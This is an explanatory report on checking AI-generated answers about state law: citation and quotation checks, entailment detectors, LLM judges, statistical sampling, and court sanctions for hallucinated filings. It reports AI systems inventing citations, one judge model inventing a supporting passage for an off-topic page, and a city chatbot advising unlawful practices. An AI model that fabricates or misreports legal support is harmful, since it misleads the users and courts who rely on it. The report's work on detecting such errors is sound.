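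A failed lookup doesn't prove that the model made the citation up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a check of 40,840 model-written citations, mostly against databases of academic papers, which don't cover US court decisions. For legal citations, the researchers used CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and recorded any they couldn't match there as "unverifiable" rather than "fabricated". More than a third of all the citations, legal and academic, were unverifiable. Software that checks state-law citations needs the same category, because a section missing from its copy of the state code may be new.

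The method in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also checks what the model wrote about the statute. Software extracts the statute's name, number and content from the answer, finds the real statute with the most similar content, and compares the two. This can find the correct number when a model describes a real rule but cites the wrong number. For state law, the search would have to be limited to one state's statutes. Colorado's definition of "employer", for example, is so close to the federal one that a wider search could match a citation to the wrong law.

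Checking a quotation is mostly a matter of comparing two strings of text, which doesn't require a language model. The difficulty is deciding how exact the match must be. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, sorted quotations from Canadian federal statutes into six levels:

- **Exact:** the words and characters are identical.
- **Normalized:** they are identical apart from spacing and emphasis.
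- **Cleaned:** they match once the software also ignores details such as quotation marks and section notes.
- **Assembled:** the quotation joins separate fragments, all of which appear in the statute.
- **Partial:** at least half of the fragments appear.
- **Unsupported:** the quotation meets none of these tests.

The researchers accepted the first four levels. They allowed assembled quotations because their model often joined a provision's opening words to the one subparagraph that applied, which is a normal way to quote a statute.

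A quotation assembled from fragments of a statute can leave out an exception. Suppose a statute reads, "A tenant who pays late, unless the landlord agreed to the delay, owes a fee of $50." An answer that quotes it as "A tenant who pays late owes a fee of $50" would pass a check that only looks for each fragment in the text. A stricter program could flag any skipped passage that contains a word like "unless" or "except".

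Quotation checks matter most when a model answers from memory. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to answer legal questions with quotations, and 80% of its quotations passed when it was given the statute, compared with only 17% when it wasn't. Larger models probably quote better from memory, but the check takes little enough computation to run on every answer.

### Is the text still in force?

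To check whether a rule is in force, software needs every version of the section, the dates each one applied, and the date that matters to the user. For a rent increase in March, it would select the version of Section 21 that took effect in January and find that "5 percent" no longer appears there.

The dates when a law is in force aren't always available. The Nevada section on unemployment stayed in force until an official sent a notice or a deadline passed, so software that stored only fixed dates could have chosen the wrong version of the section.

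A section that is still in force can also contain an expired rule, such as Michigan's old benefit formula. Software that checks only whether the section is in force would miss the expired rule. To catch it, the software would have to compare the dates in the rule with the dates of the person's claim.

*CaseFacts* (2026), a test of fact-checking on US Supreme Court decisions, labels "Refuted" and "Overruled" claims separately. This distinction would be useful for statutes too. A reader who learns that the 5 percent limit used to be correct will know to look for an amendment, and may still need the old limit for a dispute about last year's rent.

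### How researchers score citations

The fourth check asks whether the cited text entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. Liu, Zhang and Liang, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two scores for this, based on judgments by human raters:

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the outside world

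Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

A citation that supports just part of a statement counts toward precision only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. This avoids penalizing an answer for combining sources.

Suppose a second AI system gives the tenant a better answer, with four sentences and five citations:

| Sentence | Sections cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
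|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord must usually give 60 days' written notice. | 20 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Landlords who live in the building are exempt from this rule, and no increase can exceed 8 percent a year. | 27 and 21 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| A tenant who gets late notice can put off paying the increase. | 22 and 30 (on parking) | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Most landlords give more notice than they have to. | None | No | – |

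Three of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 0.75. Four of the five citations count, so citation precision is 0.80. The harmonic mean of recall and precision, called citation F1, is about 0.77.

If the second sentence had cited only Section 27, it would not have been fully supported, and that citation would no longer have counted. Recall and precision would both have fallen to 0.50.

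These scores measure how easily a reader can verify an answer, not whether it is true. The first system's answer would score 0.67 on both measures if the raters checked it against last year's Section 21, even though one of its two supported claims is out of date and the other omits an exemption.

A test of four AI search engines in early 2023 found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Those products are too old to indicate how current ones perform, but later studies still use the same kinds of measures.

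Newer systems automate the raters' work. *L-MARS* (2025) describes one that splits a legal answer into individual claims and uses a language model to compare each claim with its cited source. The system has separate labels for claims with no citation, claims whose source can't be reached, and claims whose source doesn't support them. It doesn't count support from any other document, so it can still flag a fabricated link when a real source supports the claim.

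*GANDR* (2026) requires the model to cite a rule after every claim, using the exact identifier of a rule that the search returned. A simple program can then find any missing or invented identifier, so the only remaining check is whether each cited rule supports the claim.

### Detectors tested on legal answers

Software can judge whether a source supports an answer by using an entailment model, usually a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts. The model estimates whether the first text supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a long answer, software typically compares each sentence of the answer with every sentence in the source and keeps the best match. This can fail when a claim depends on two provisions, because neither supports it alone.

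Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, compared entailment models with other detectors. They started with answers that GPT-4 had written from retrieved legal texts and that legal professionals had verified. GPT-4o then made small changes so that the texts no longer supported the answers. In one original answer, the duty to preserve documents ends when a party no longer expects a lawsuit. GPT-4o changed this to when the party files a motion to dismiss.

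The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting text shared with the source | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Comparing embeddings | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| Entailment model (HEM V1) | 0.59 | 3.0 |
| Asking GPT-4o whether the source supports the answer | 0.76 | 2.2 |
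| Having Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the claims, then check them | 0.77 | 26.1 |

The first two methods did no better than guessing because the altered answers kept most of the original words. The last method was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o but took about twelve times as long. These results may not hold for real errors, since a model planted the mistakes and left most sentences unchanged.

Newer models are much better at catching some citation errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs, replaced some with wrong ones, and had fourteen model configurations judge whether the cited text supported the statement it was cited for. They caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation led to an unrelated case.

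The models did far worse at catching citations that gave the right case but the wrong page. On court opinions, they caught between 37% and 61% of these errors. The table shows results for four of the models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told them to check the exact page and any quoted words.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Good citations flagged, stricter prompt |
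|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 68% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 52% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 78% | 49% |

With the stricter prompt, the models caught more errors but also wrongly flagged more good citations. False alarms matter because most citations in an ordinary document are fine. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five give the wrong page. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 would flag about three of those five and 12 of the 95 good ones, so only one flag in five would be right.

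Models often accepted a page just because it was on the right subject. In one example, the quoted words were about judging statements in context, but the cited page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a supporting passage. Under the grading instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, "topical overlap alone is not support."

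A plain text search could have caught some of the errors without a language model. Most of the citations to wrong pages included a quotation, and when GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. It therefore makes sense to search for the quotation first and use a language model only on the citations that pass.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) used 1,300 excerpts, most of them from court briefs with planted errors, to test AI agents that could search legal databases. The best agent, which used GPT-5, caught 84% of the errors, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Its F1 score of 55% implies a precision of about 41%, so more than half of its flags were false alarms.

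Both studies tested citations to court decisions, so they don't provide an error rate for statutes. In a statute citation, the closest equivalent to a wrong page number is a wrong subsection, as in the California deposit example. A wrong subsection may be easier to catch because subsection labels are part of the statute's text, whereas some of the agents' failures occurred because public copies of court decisions lacked page numbers.

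### How language models act as judges

A language model can also grade a whole answer, as in the tests of bill summaries. The simplest method is to ask the model for one overall rating, but a lawyer can't tell from a rating what is wrong with the answer. Giving the model a rubric, a list of specific errors to look for, is more useful.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, built such a judge for Chinese law. Their test has 3,414 questions and defines 27 types of error, 19 of them about the law itself and the rest about how an agent plans, remembers and uses its tools. The grading has three steps:

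1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the correct answer to each question into a checklist, with every item linked to one type of legal error.
2. Legal experts review the checklist and fix any mistakes.
3. A judge model reads the answer along with the agent's searches and reasoning. It decides whether each error occurred and marks the passage responsible.

The judge gets seven separate prompts, one for each family of errors, so it has to look for only a few kinds of mistake at a time. Several of the types apply directly to statutes:

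| Error type | The researchers' example |
|---|---|
| Source fabrication | Citing Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles |
| Granularity error | Citing paragraph 2 of an article when the rule is in paragraph 1 |
| Exception omission | Discussing liability for breach of contract without the exemption for force majeure, an event beyond a party's control |
| Out-of-context quoting | Quoting the rule on when a loan contract takes effect, without the limit "between natural persons" |

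A missing exception counts as an error only if it decides the outcome, which keeps the judge from penalizing every short answer.

The judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of a sample of decisions, while the experts agreed with each other 95.1% of the time. The judge found at least one legal error in the work behind 68% of correct answers, so a test that scored only the final answer would have missed these errors.

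That rate is probably higher than ordinary users would see. The researchers kept many of the questions only because six other models had failed them on every attempt. A single flag also counts against an answer, so if a judge wrongly flagged each of the 19 types of legal error 2% of the time, independently, about a third of perfect answers would appear to contain an error.

AI judges also make mistakes when the reference answer they work from is too short. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with human graders on 88.3% of answers about Korean statutes. It sometimes accepted generic answers that didn't name the responsible body, such as the Ministry of National Defense. More often, it marked down answers for correct details that the reference answer didn't include.

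Xu and colleagues took some precautions against such errors. They used a judge model from a different family than the models that wrote the questions and answers, which reduces the risk of a model scoring its own output too highly. They also required the judge to analyze the statute before reading the answer's conclusion, and to name a specific defect whenever it gave less than full marks.

### Why judges miss what isn't there

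The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They created 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a flawed copy. In 298 pairs the flawed copy left out a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it added or altered one. A judge model with access to the transcript graded both notes without being told which was flawed.

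The researchers tested eight versions of the judge and measured how often each one gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. A rate of 0.50 is no better than a coin flip. The rates ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when facts had been added or altered, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when facts were missing.

Telling the judge to check for omissions made it flag more notes overall, but it was barely better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Without that instruction, one version flagged 10% of the notes with a missing fact and 9% of the complete ones. With it, that version flagged 40% and 32%.

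According to the researchers, the judge can compare an added fact with the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no text to examine. To find missing facts, they had the model list the important facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The version that caught the most flagged 37% of the notes with a missing fact and 6% of the complete ones. This was an improvement, but it still missed most of the flawed notes.

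Most of the judges in this study ran without extended reasoning, and the best method worked well only when the model was allowed to reason. Allowing more reasoning might therefore narrow the gap. However, the weakness wasn't unique to one company's model, because a Gemini judge showed it too.

Legal research has not measured this contrast as directly. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test on Korean judicial tasks, lists omission among the main ways models fail and describes such errors as "directionally correct, materially incomplete". *LexAgentHallu* includes missing exceptions in its rubric, but its main figure for agreement between the judge and experts, 86.9%, covers all error types together, so the judge could still be poor at spotting omissions.

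The DeCE method for grading legal answers also checks for each required point, and its grades matched experts' judgments well, which is some evidence that the solution works in law. For the tenant's question, software could list every condition and exception in the chapter on rent, then look for each one in the answer. The list would include "Landlords who live in the building are exempt", and the first system's answer would fail because it omits that exception.

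The method works only if the list is complete. If the exemption were in a different chapter and Section 20 didn't refer to it, software that read only the chapter on rent would leave the exemption off the list and pass the answer as complete.

### Asking the same question several times

Software can also look for warning signs without consulting the law. In repeated sampling, it sends a model the same question several times and compares the answers. The idea is that the answers will agree if the model has learned the rule and differ if it hasn't.

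Curran and colleagues had ten replies to each question and counted how many times the most common one appeared word for word. The more often it appeared, the less likely it was to contain an error. This count had a correlation of −0.89 with the error rate and −0.94 with the rate of major errors. A correlation of −1 would mean that the error rate fell at every step as agreement rose.

Those figures make the method look more precise than it is. They appear to compare the average error rates of ten groups of replies, from those that appeared once to those that appeared all ten times. A strong trend across groups doesn't show how well agreement predicts whether a particular reply is right. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was weaker, at −0.60, and not statistically significant at the 5% level. The word-for-word comparison also counted replies as different when they stated the same rule in different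 words.

A model can be consistently wrong if it learned the wrong rule, for example because most of its training text describes a law that has since changed. In Feng's test, both models repeated some outdated Medicaid limits, and a check for agreement could have missed those errors.

Disagreement doesn't always mean that an answer is wrong, either. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested models on 500 hard questions from federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. Each question summarized the facts and both sides' arguments, then asked which side should win. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, with the randomness setting at zero.

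A model counted as unstable on a question if it didn't choose the same side all 20 times. A model that chose one side 14 times and the other six would have a stability of 14 ÷ 20, or 70%.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was by far the most stable, but it agreed with the court only slightly more often than chance, partly because these were close cases on which the judges themselves had disagreed. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

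Instability also depended heavily on the model. All three models gave unstable answers to only 24 of the 500 questions, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the law is unsettled.

The researchers left out cases that depended on state law, and their questions were much harder than most that a tenant would ask. If a model gives three different deadlines for returning a deposit, at least two must be wrong for any one set of facts. But if its answers differ on whether an advertising restriction goes further than necessary, both may be reasonable, and a lawyer would want to see the arguments for each.

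## What must a person check, and what has happened when nobody did?

Before relying on an AI answer about state law, a person should open the law itself, confirm that it is in force and supports the answer, and look for anything the answer leaves out. Software can help with the first steps but is weakest at finding omissions. Many people skip all of these steps. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 court cases involving false material from AI by late November 2026.

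### Checking one answer

Suppose a woman in Oregon has a permanent injury and can work only 20 hours a week. She asks a chatbot whether she can collect unemployment benefits while looking for part-time jobs. It replies that she can't, because Oregon requires claimants to be available for work, and it cites the right section of the state code.

A full check of this answer has seven steps. The table pairs each step with a mistake it would catch. Most of these mistakes appear in earlier sections.

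| Step | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Open the official text, not a private copy | One website's outdated wording of Oregon's work search rule |
| 2. Confirm which version applied on the date that matters | The old subsection number for California's deposit deadline |
| 3. Read the whole section | A quotation of California's overpayment rule that stops before "unless" |
| 4. Look up definitions and cross-references | Reading "base period employer" in Colorado as any past employer |
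| 5. Look for exceptions elsewhere in the code | Listing a required report that another section has abolished |
| 6. Check regulations and agency guidance | Reporting that Nevada has no rule on part-time work search |
| 7. Check court decisions | Relying on Missouri's camping law after the state's highest court struck it down |

The chatbot's answer would probably pass the first five steps. The section exists, is in force, and requires claimants to be available for work. The answer fails at step six, because Oregon's regulation has an exception for people with a permanent or long-term impairment who remain "available for some work". At step seven, she could find the 2026 appeals board decision that quotes this exception.

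The sources she finds don't all carry the same weight. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a blog post, a dissenting opinion, an agency's FAQ page and a controlling statute can't support the same kind of claim. If the agency's FAQ page conflicts with its regulation, she should rely on the regulation.

Step seven is the hardest without a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that let anyone compare AI-written legal work with real court records. These tools are more useful for checking a case the answer names than for finding a decision it never mentioned.

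Reading the law before the AI's explanation of it also helps. Westlaw's answer that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits was wrong, but it cited four real provisions and explained how they fitted together. Someone who started with the explanation could easily have read the provisions as support for it.

### Why "this state has no such law" is harder to verify

A reader can check an answer that cites a rule by opening the cited section. If the rule isn't there, the answer is wrong, and the reader may know within minutes. The answer "This state has no such law" is harder to check because there is no cited section to open. A single provision would disprove it, but that provision could be anywhere, under a name the reader doesn't expect.

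It is impractical to prove such an answer by reading all of a state's law. StateCodes contains about 36,000 statutory sections for the average state. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 100 hours, not counting the state's regulations.

In practice, a person can check the places where the law is most likely to appear. They can go through the table of contents for the relevant chapter, then search the code for several terms, including those other states use, and then look at the regulations and the agency's website. Existing surveys also help, but a state's absence from one proves little, since even the Labor Department's lawyers overlooked provisions in their own comparison. A phone call to the agency may turn up an unwritten practice or an internal memo.

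The result should then describe the search, for example: "I found no provision in the unemployment chapter or its regulations as of December 1, 2026, searching for 'part-time', 'full-time' and 'hours'." This is more honest than a flat "no", and the next person to check can see that the search did not include "available for some work".

### Checking many answers with a sample

A lawyer can check every answer in a fifty-state survey of one question. With 20 questions there are 1,000 answers, and most organizations would check a random sample. They then need to know how far the sample's accuracy could be from the accuracy of all 1,000 answers.

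In the hand check of 30 outputs mentioned earlier, the models cited the right section 22 times, or 73%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method that captures it in about 95 of every 100 samples. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

Interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share that were right (0.733), n is the number checked (30) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. This gives (0.797 ± 0.171) ÷ 1.128, or about 56% to 86%. So the models may have cited the wrong section anywhere from about 14% to 44% of the time.

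Checking ten times as many citations only narrows the interval to a third of its width. If 220 of 300 citations had been right, the interval would run from 68% to 78%.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that every answer is correct. If 10% of all the answers were wrong, the chance of drawing 30 correct ones would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. A clean sample of 30 therefore makes an error rate above 10% unlikely but leaves 5% quite possible. After n checks with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ n, so a checker would need about 300 checks with no errors to show that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong.

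The checker should sample the "yes" and "no" answers separately. Suppose a tool gives 200 "yes" answers and 800 "no" answers. A random sample of 50 would contain only about ten "yes" answers, too few to reveal much. The checker instead takes 50 of each kind and finds these errors:

| Tool's answer | Total | Wrong in the sample of 50 | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 200 | 10 (20%) | 40 |
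| "No" | 800 | 5 (10%) | 80 |

The correct estimate of the error rate is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. Adding the two samples together would give 15%, which is too high because it ignores that "no" answers are four times as common.

The bigger problem is in the "no" answers, even though they look more reliable. The tool found about 160 real provisions and missed about 80, a third of those it was supposed to find. An organization that checked only the "yes" answers, which are quicker to check, would never learn about the missed provisions.

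These formulas assume that errors are independent, but in legal surveys they often aren't. Westlaw made 20 similar mistakes on the food stamp question alone. A sample should therefore include every question and many states, and if it shows several errors on one question, the checker should review every answer to that question.

### Does checking take more time than the tool saves?

A tool that answers in seconds can still save little time. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to research one state without AI, 15 minutes to check a cited "yes", and 45 minutes to check a "no". The tool surveys fifty states and gives 15 "yes" and 35 "no" answers.

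| Approach | Lawyer's time |
|---|---|
| Research all fifty states without AI | 50 hours |
| Use the tool and check every answer | 30 hours |
| Use the tool and check only the "yes" answers | Under 4 hours |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Checking every answer still saves 20 hours, and nearly all of the remaining work is on the "no" answers. Skipping that work would make the tool appear to save much more time, but it would leave most of the errors in place with a tool like the Lexis+ AI survey, which missed 71% of the provisions in the answer key.

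Even researchers limit their checking. Afane and colleagues fully rechecked only their own tool's apparent errors. Paraphrased answers take longer to verify than quotations.

People can also miss errors that are in front of them. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had adopted rules for using AI and trained over 200 people, yet he filed a brief with quotations that didn't exist. After learning of the problem, he submitted a "correction" that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

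Opposing lawyers miss errors too, even though they have good reason to look for them. According to the ABA Journal, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations to cases that turned out not to exist. In another case, a court refused to award sanctions to the other side partly because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications until the court raised them.

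Some errors have got past judges. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) recounts how a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained made-up quotations and misdescribed rulings. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. The next month, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case that Charlotin lists under both "prosecutor" and "judge". These cases show that several trained readers can miss an AI error, but not how often careful readers do, because court records contain only the errors that somebody eventually caught.

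When the person who files a document doesn't check it, someone else has to. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an appeal in which the court had to verify each citation. The court then ordered the lawyers to pay the other side's fees of more than $30,000, double costs, and $15,000 each in punitive sanctions.

### What the court cases show

Charlotin's database is the fullest record of these failures. It covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations. Many courts gave only a warning, not a sanction. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many people filed AI-assisted documents without a problem.

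The database had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It has more than tripled since then, but the number of new cases each quarter seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November.

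Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks the cases are few "all things considered". His explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, though the newest model it names, GPT-5.1, is no longer current.

Part of the decline may also be due to a delay in finding cases. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the database held 2,203 cases, 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. That 939 is over 200 more than the database had at the end of 2025, so many older decisions must have been added later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

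Fabricated statutes rarely appear in the database. On a copy of its page from early May 2026, only one of the 50 most recent decisions, from a federal court in Alaska, was marked as involving an invented "legal norm". Nearly all the others involved court decisions. This fits the finding that models seldom invent whole laws. It may also mean that courts are less likely to notice when a real statute is misdescribed.

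Nebraska's Supreme Court did notice one. In March 2026 it decided *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal in which the husband's lawyer had filed a brief full of false authorities. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, lists 20 problematic ones:

| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Fictitious case | 4 |
| Case with an incorrect citation | 6 |
| Real case, misquoted or misdescribed | 7 |
| Real statute or court rule, misquoted | 3 |

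Someone who checked only whether each authority existed could have passed at least half of them. The brief quoted the statute, section 43-2923 on the best interests of children, as calling for "frequent, continuing, and meaningful contact with both parents". The cited provision actually requires a parenting arrangement that provides for things like the child's safety, health and stability. The false wording favored a father who wanted more time with his child.

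The lawyer denied using AI, blaming a cracked laptop screen and a draft filed by mistake. The court held that whether AI was involved made no difference, because existing rules forbid lawyers to submit fictitious authority. It struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. The client therefore lost the chance to have the court consider his arguments about parenting time and money.

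In another 2026 case, lawyers for the insurer State Farm filed motions that cited false legal authorities in a dispute over rebuilding a fire-damaged home near Los Angeles. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* records that one of them had used Irys, an AI tool made for lawyers, and had not verified some of the citations. The homeowner's lawyers found the errors, and State Farm's law firm apologized and filed corrected versions. The general press reported the story in August, including LAist in *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026).

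The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $999.99. According to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, a sanction of $1,000 would have required a notice to the State Bar of California. In April, a federal judge in northern California had fined a lawyer $1,001 over errors linked to CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product.

Specialized tools appear in other cases too. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 117 named the AI tool, most often ChatGPT, but roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Readers can't tell from these numbers which tools are safer, because the database doesn't record how many people use each one.

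### New York City's business chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in the fall of 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. In early 2024, journalists tested it and found answers that would have led owners to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists several:

- Employers could take a share of their workers' tips.
- Landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 housing vouchers.
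- Shops could refuse cash, although a city law from 2020 forbids this.

The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong. Any of these answers could have hurt someone who would never have seen the conversation, such as a waiter or a tenant.

The city's commissioner for small business knew that a chatbot could give wrong information. In a panel discussion reported by The Markup (2024), he mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds and said, "That can't happen to government."

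The city kept the chatbot online and added warnings. THE CITY (2024) reported that the page told users to "always double-check" the answers and not to treat them as legal advice. This moved the checking to shop owners, who had come to the chatbot because they didn't know the rules. The city also improved some answers and seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would answer.

In March 2025, a year after the first reports of its errors, the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still "appears to be unable to provide accurate or consistent information". A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, 2026.

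The city's main failure was in its testing. Someone who knew the rules would probably have found these errors before the launch by testing the chatbot on a few dozen questions with known answers. The chatbot was built on models that are now old, and a current model would probably get the minimum wage right.

### Who answers for a mistake?

A lawyer is responsible for everything they file, whatever tools they used to write it. In *Prososki*, the Nebraska court applied four ordinary duties from its rules of professional conduct. A lawyer must not knowingly make false statements of law to a court and must correct any they have made. They must be competent, which includes understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. They must also be reasonably diligent, and they must make only arguments that have a genuine basis in law.

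The American Bar Association gives similar advice in its Formal Opinion 512. In the passages that Vaquill quotes, managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on AI, and the amount of checking needed depends on "the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". A lawyer might reasonably check a list of ideas for arguments lightly, but can't justify filing a citation to a source that nobody has opened.

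The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned in an April 2026 case involving CoCounsel, a paid professional product, that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

By Vaquill's count, the median payment in US cases involving lawyers was $3,000, including fines and the other side's legal fees. The largest was about $110,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. About one in five of the entries recorded a professional sanction.

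How a lawyer responds to an error can matter as much as the error itself. The court in *Couvrette* found that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that depended on them, and it called this a coverup. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had not been forthcoming about false citations. According to Vaquill, the court said she would probably have faced a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility.

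Some courts have also added requirements aimed at false citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings. The Texas proposal better fits the errors in *Prososki* because it covers misquotations of real authorities. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it.

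People who represent themselves are also responsible for their filings. *AZ Court of Appeals* (Small, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an Arizona appeals court warned it could sanction anyone who cites fake cases, including people without lawyers and people who meant no harm. Courts have mostly been lenient with self-represented people. They were involved in 28 of the 50 decisions on the May 2026 copy of Charlotin's page, and none of those entries shows a fine, while half of the 18 entries involving lawyers show a payment. But a self-represented person can still lose an argument. An Iowa court treated one person's issues as waived because no valid authority supported the filing.

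Companies can be liable for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case behind the New York commissioner's remark, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who relied on its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision concerned the airline's own policy and doesn't bind US courts, so it only partly indicates what would happen if a landlord's chatbot misstated a tenant's rights.

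It is harder to hold a government agency to a wrong answer it gave. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a federal employee had given a former Navy welder an outdated rule on how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He followed the advice and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay him for those months, because the statute in force didn't allow it. State courts have their own rules, which are sometimes more generous to people who relied on wrong advice. Still, a person who relies on a state agency's chatbot may have to bear the consequences of its mistake, so agencies have a strong reason to test these tools before releasing them.

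### People who would otherwise have no help

The strongest argument for using AI despite these failures is that for people who can't get a lawyer, the realistic alternative is often a web search, a friend's guess or giving up. Courts have recognized that people who represent themselves stand to gain the most from AI, as Liu and colleagues note in their study of citation checking.

There is some evidence that current chatbots can help. In the 2026 tests described earlier, the best models answered most English questions about voting accurately and completely, and their answers about food benefits met about three-quarters of the experts' criteria. The tests didn't follow people who used the answers, so they don't show whether anyone kept a home or received benefits as a result.

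AI can also help the many people who can't find the law because they don't know the words it uses. A worker in Florida who searches the code for "unemployment" may not know that the state calls the program "Reemployment Assistance". A chatbot can supply the official term and the likely chapter even when it gets the details wrong, and the worker can then read the statute for free.

People who represent themselves in court are the least able to catch a mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that they lack commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make up cases. By Vaquill's count, they account for 885 of the database's 1,492 US entries, or about 59%. That doesn't show that they make mistakes at a higher rate than lawyers, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI in court.

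The way people without legal training ask questions may also make errors more likely. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they describe their problems in everyday terms and may start from a mistaken idea of the law, which a model may then accept and build on. The paper presents this as a plausible risk but does not measure it. A tenant who asks how to get out of a lease "because the landlord broke the 30-day rule" might get a confident plan based on a rule that doesn't exist.

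The risk also depends on what the person does with the answer. Using a chatbot to find the right form or prepare questions for a legal aid office is fairly safe, because an official or a lawyer will probably notice an error. Copying its citations into a court filing is much riskier, and so is giving up on a claim because the answer was "no", since nobody will review a claim the person didn't make. The injured Oregon woman would do better to apply anyway, because the agency would have to decide her claim under its own regulation, and she could appeal if it refused.
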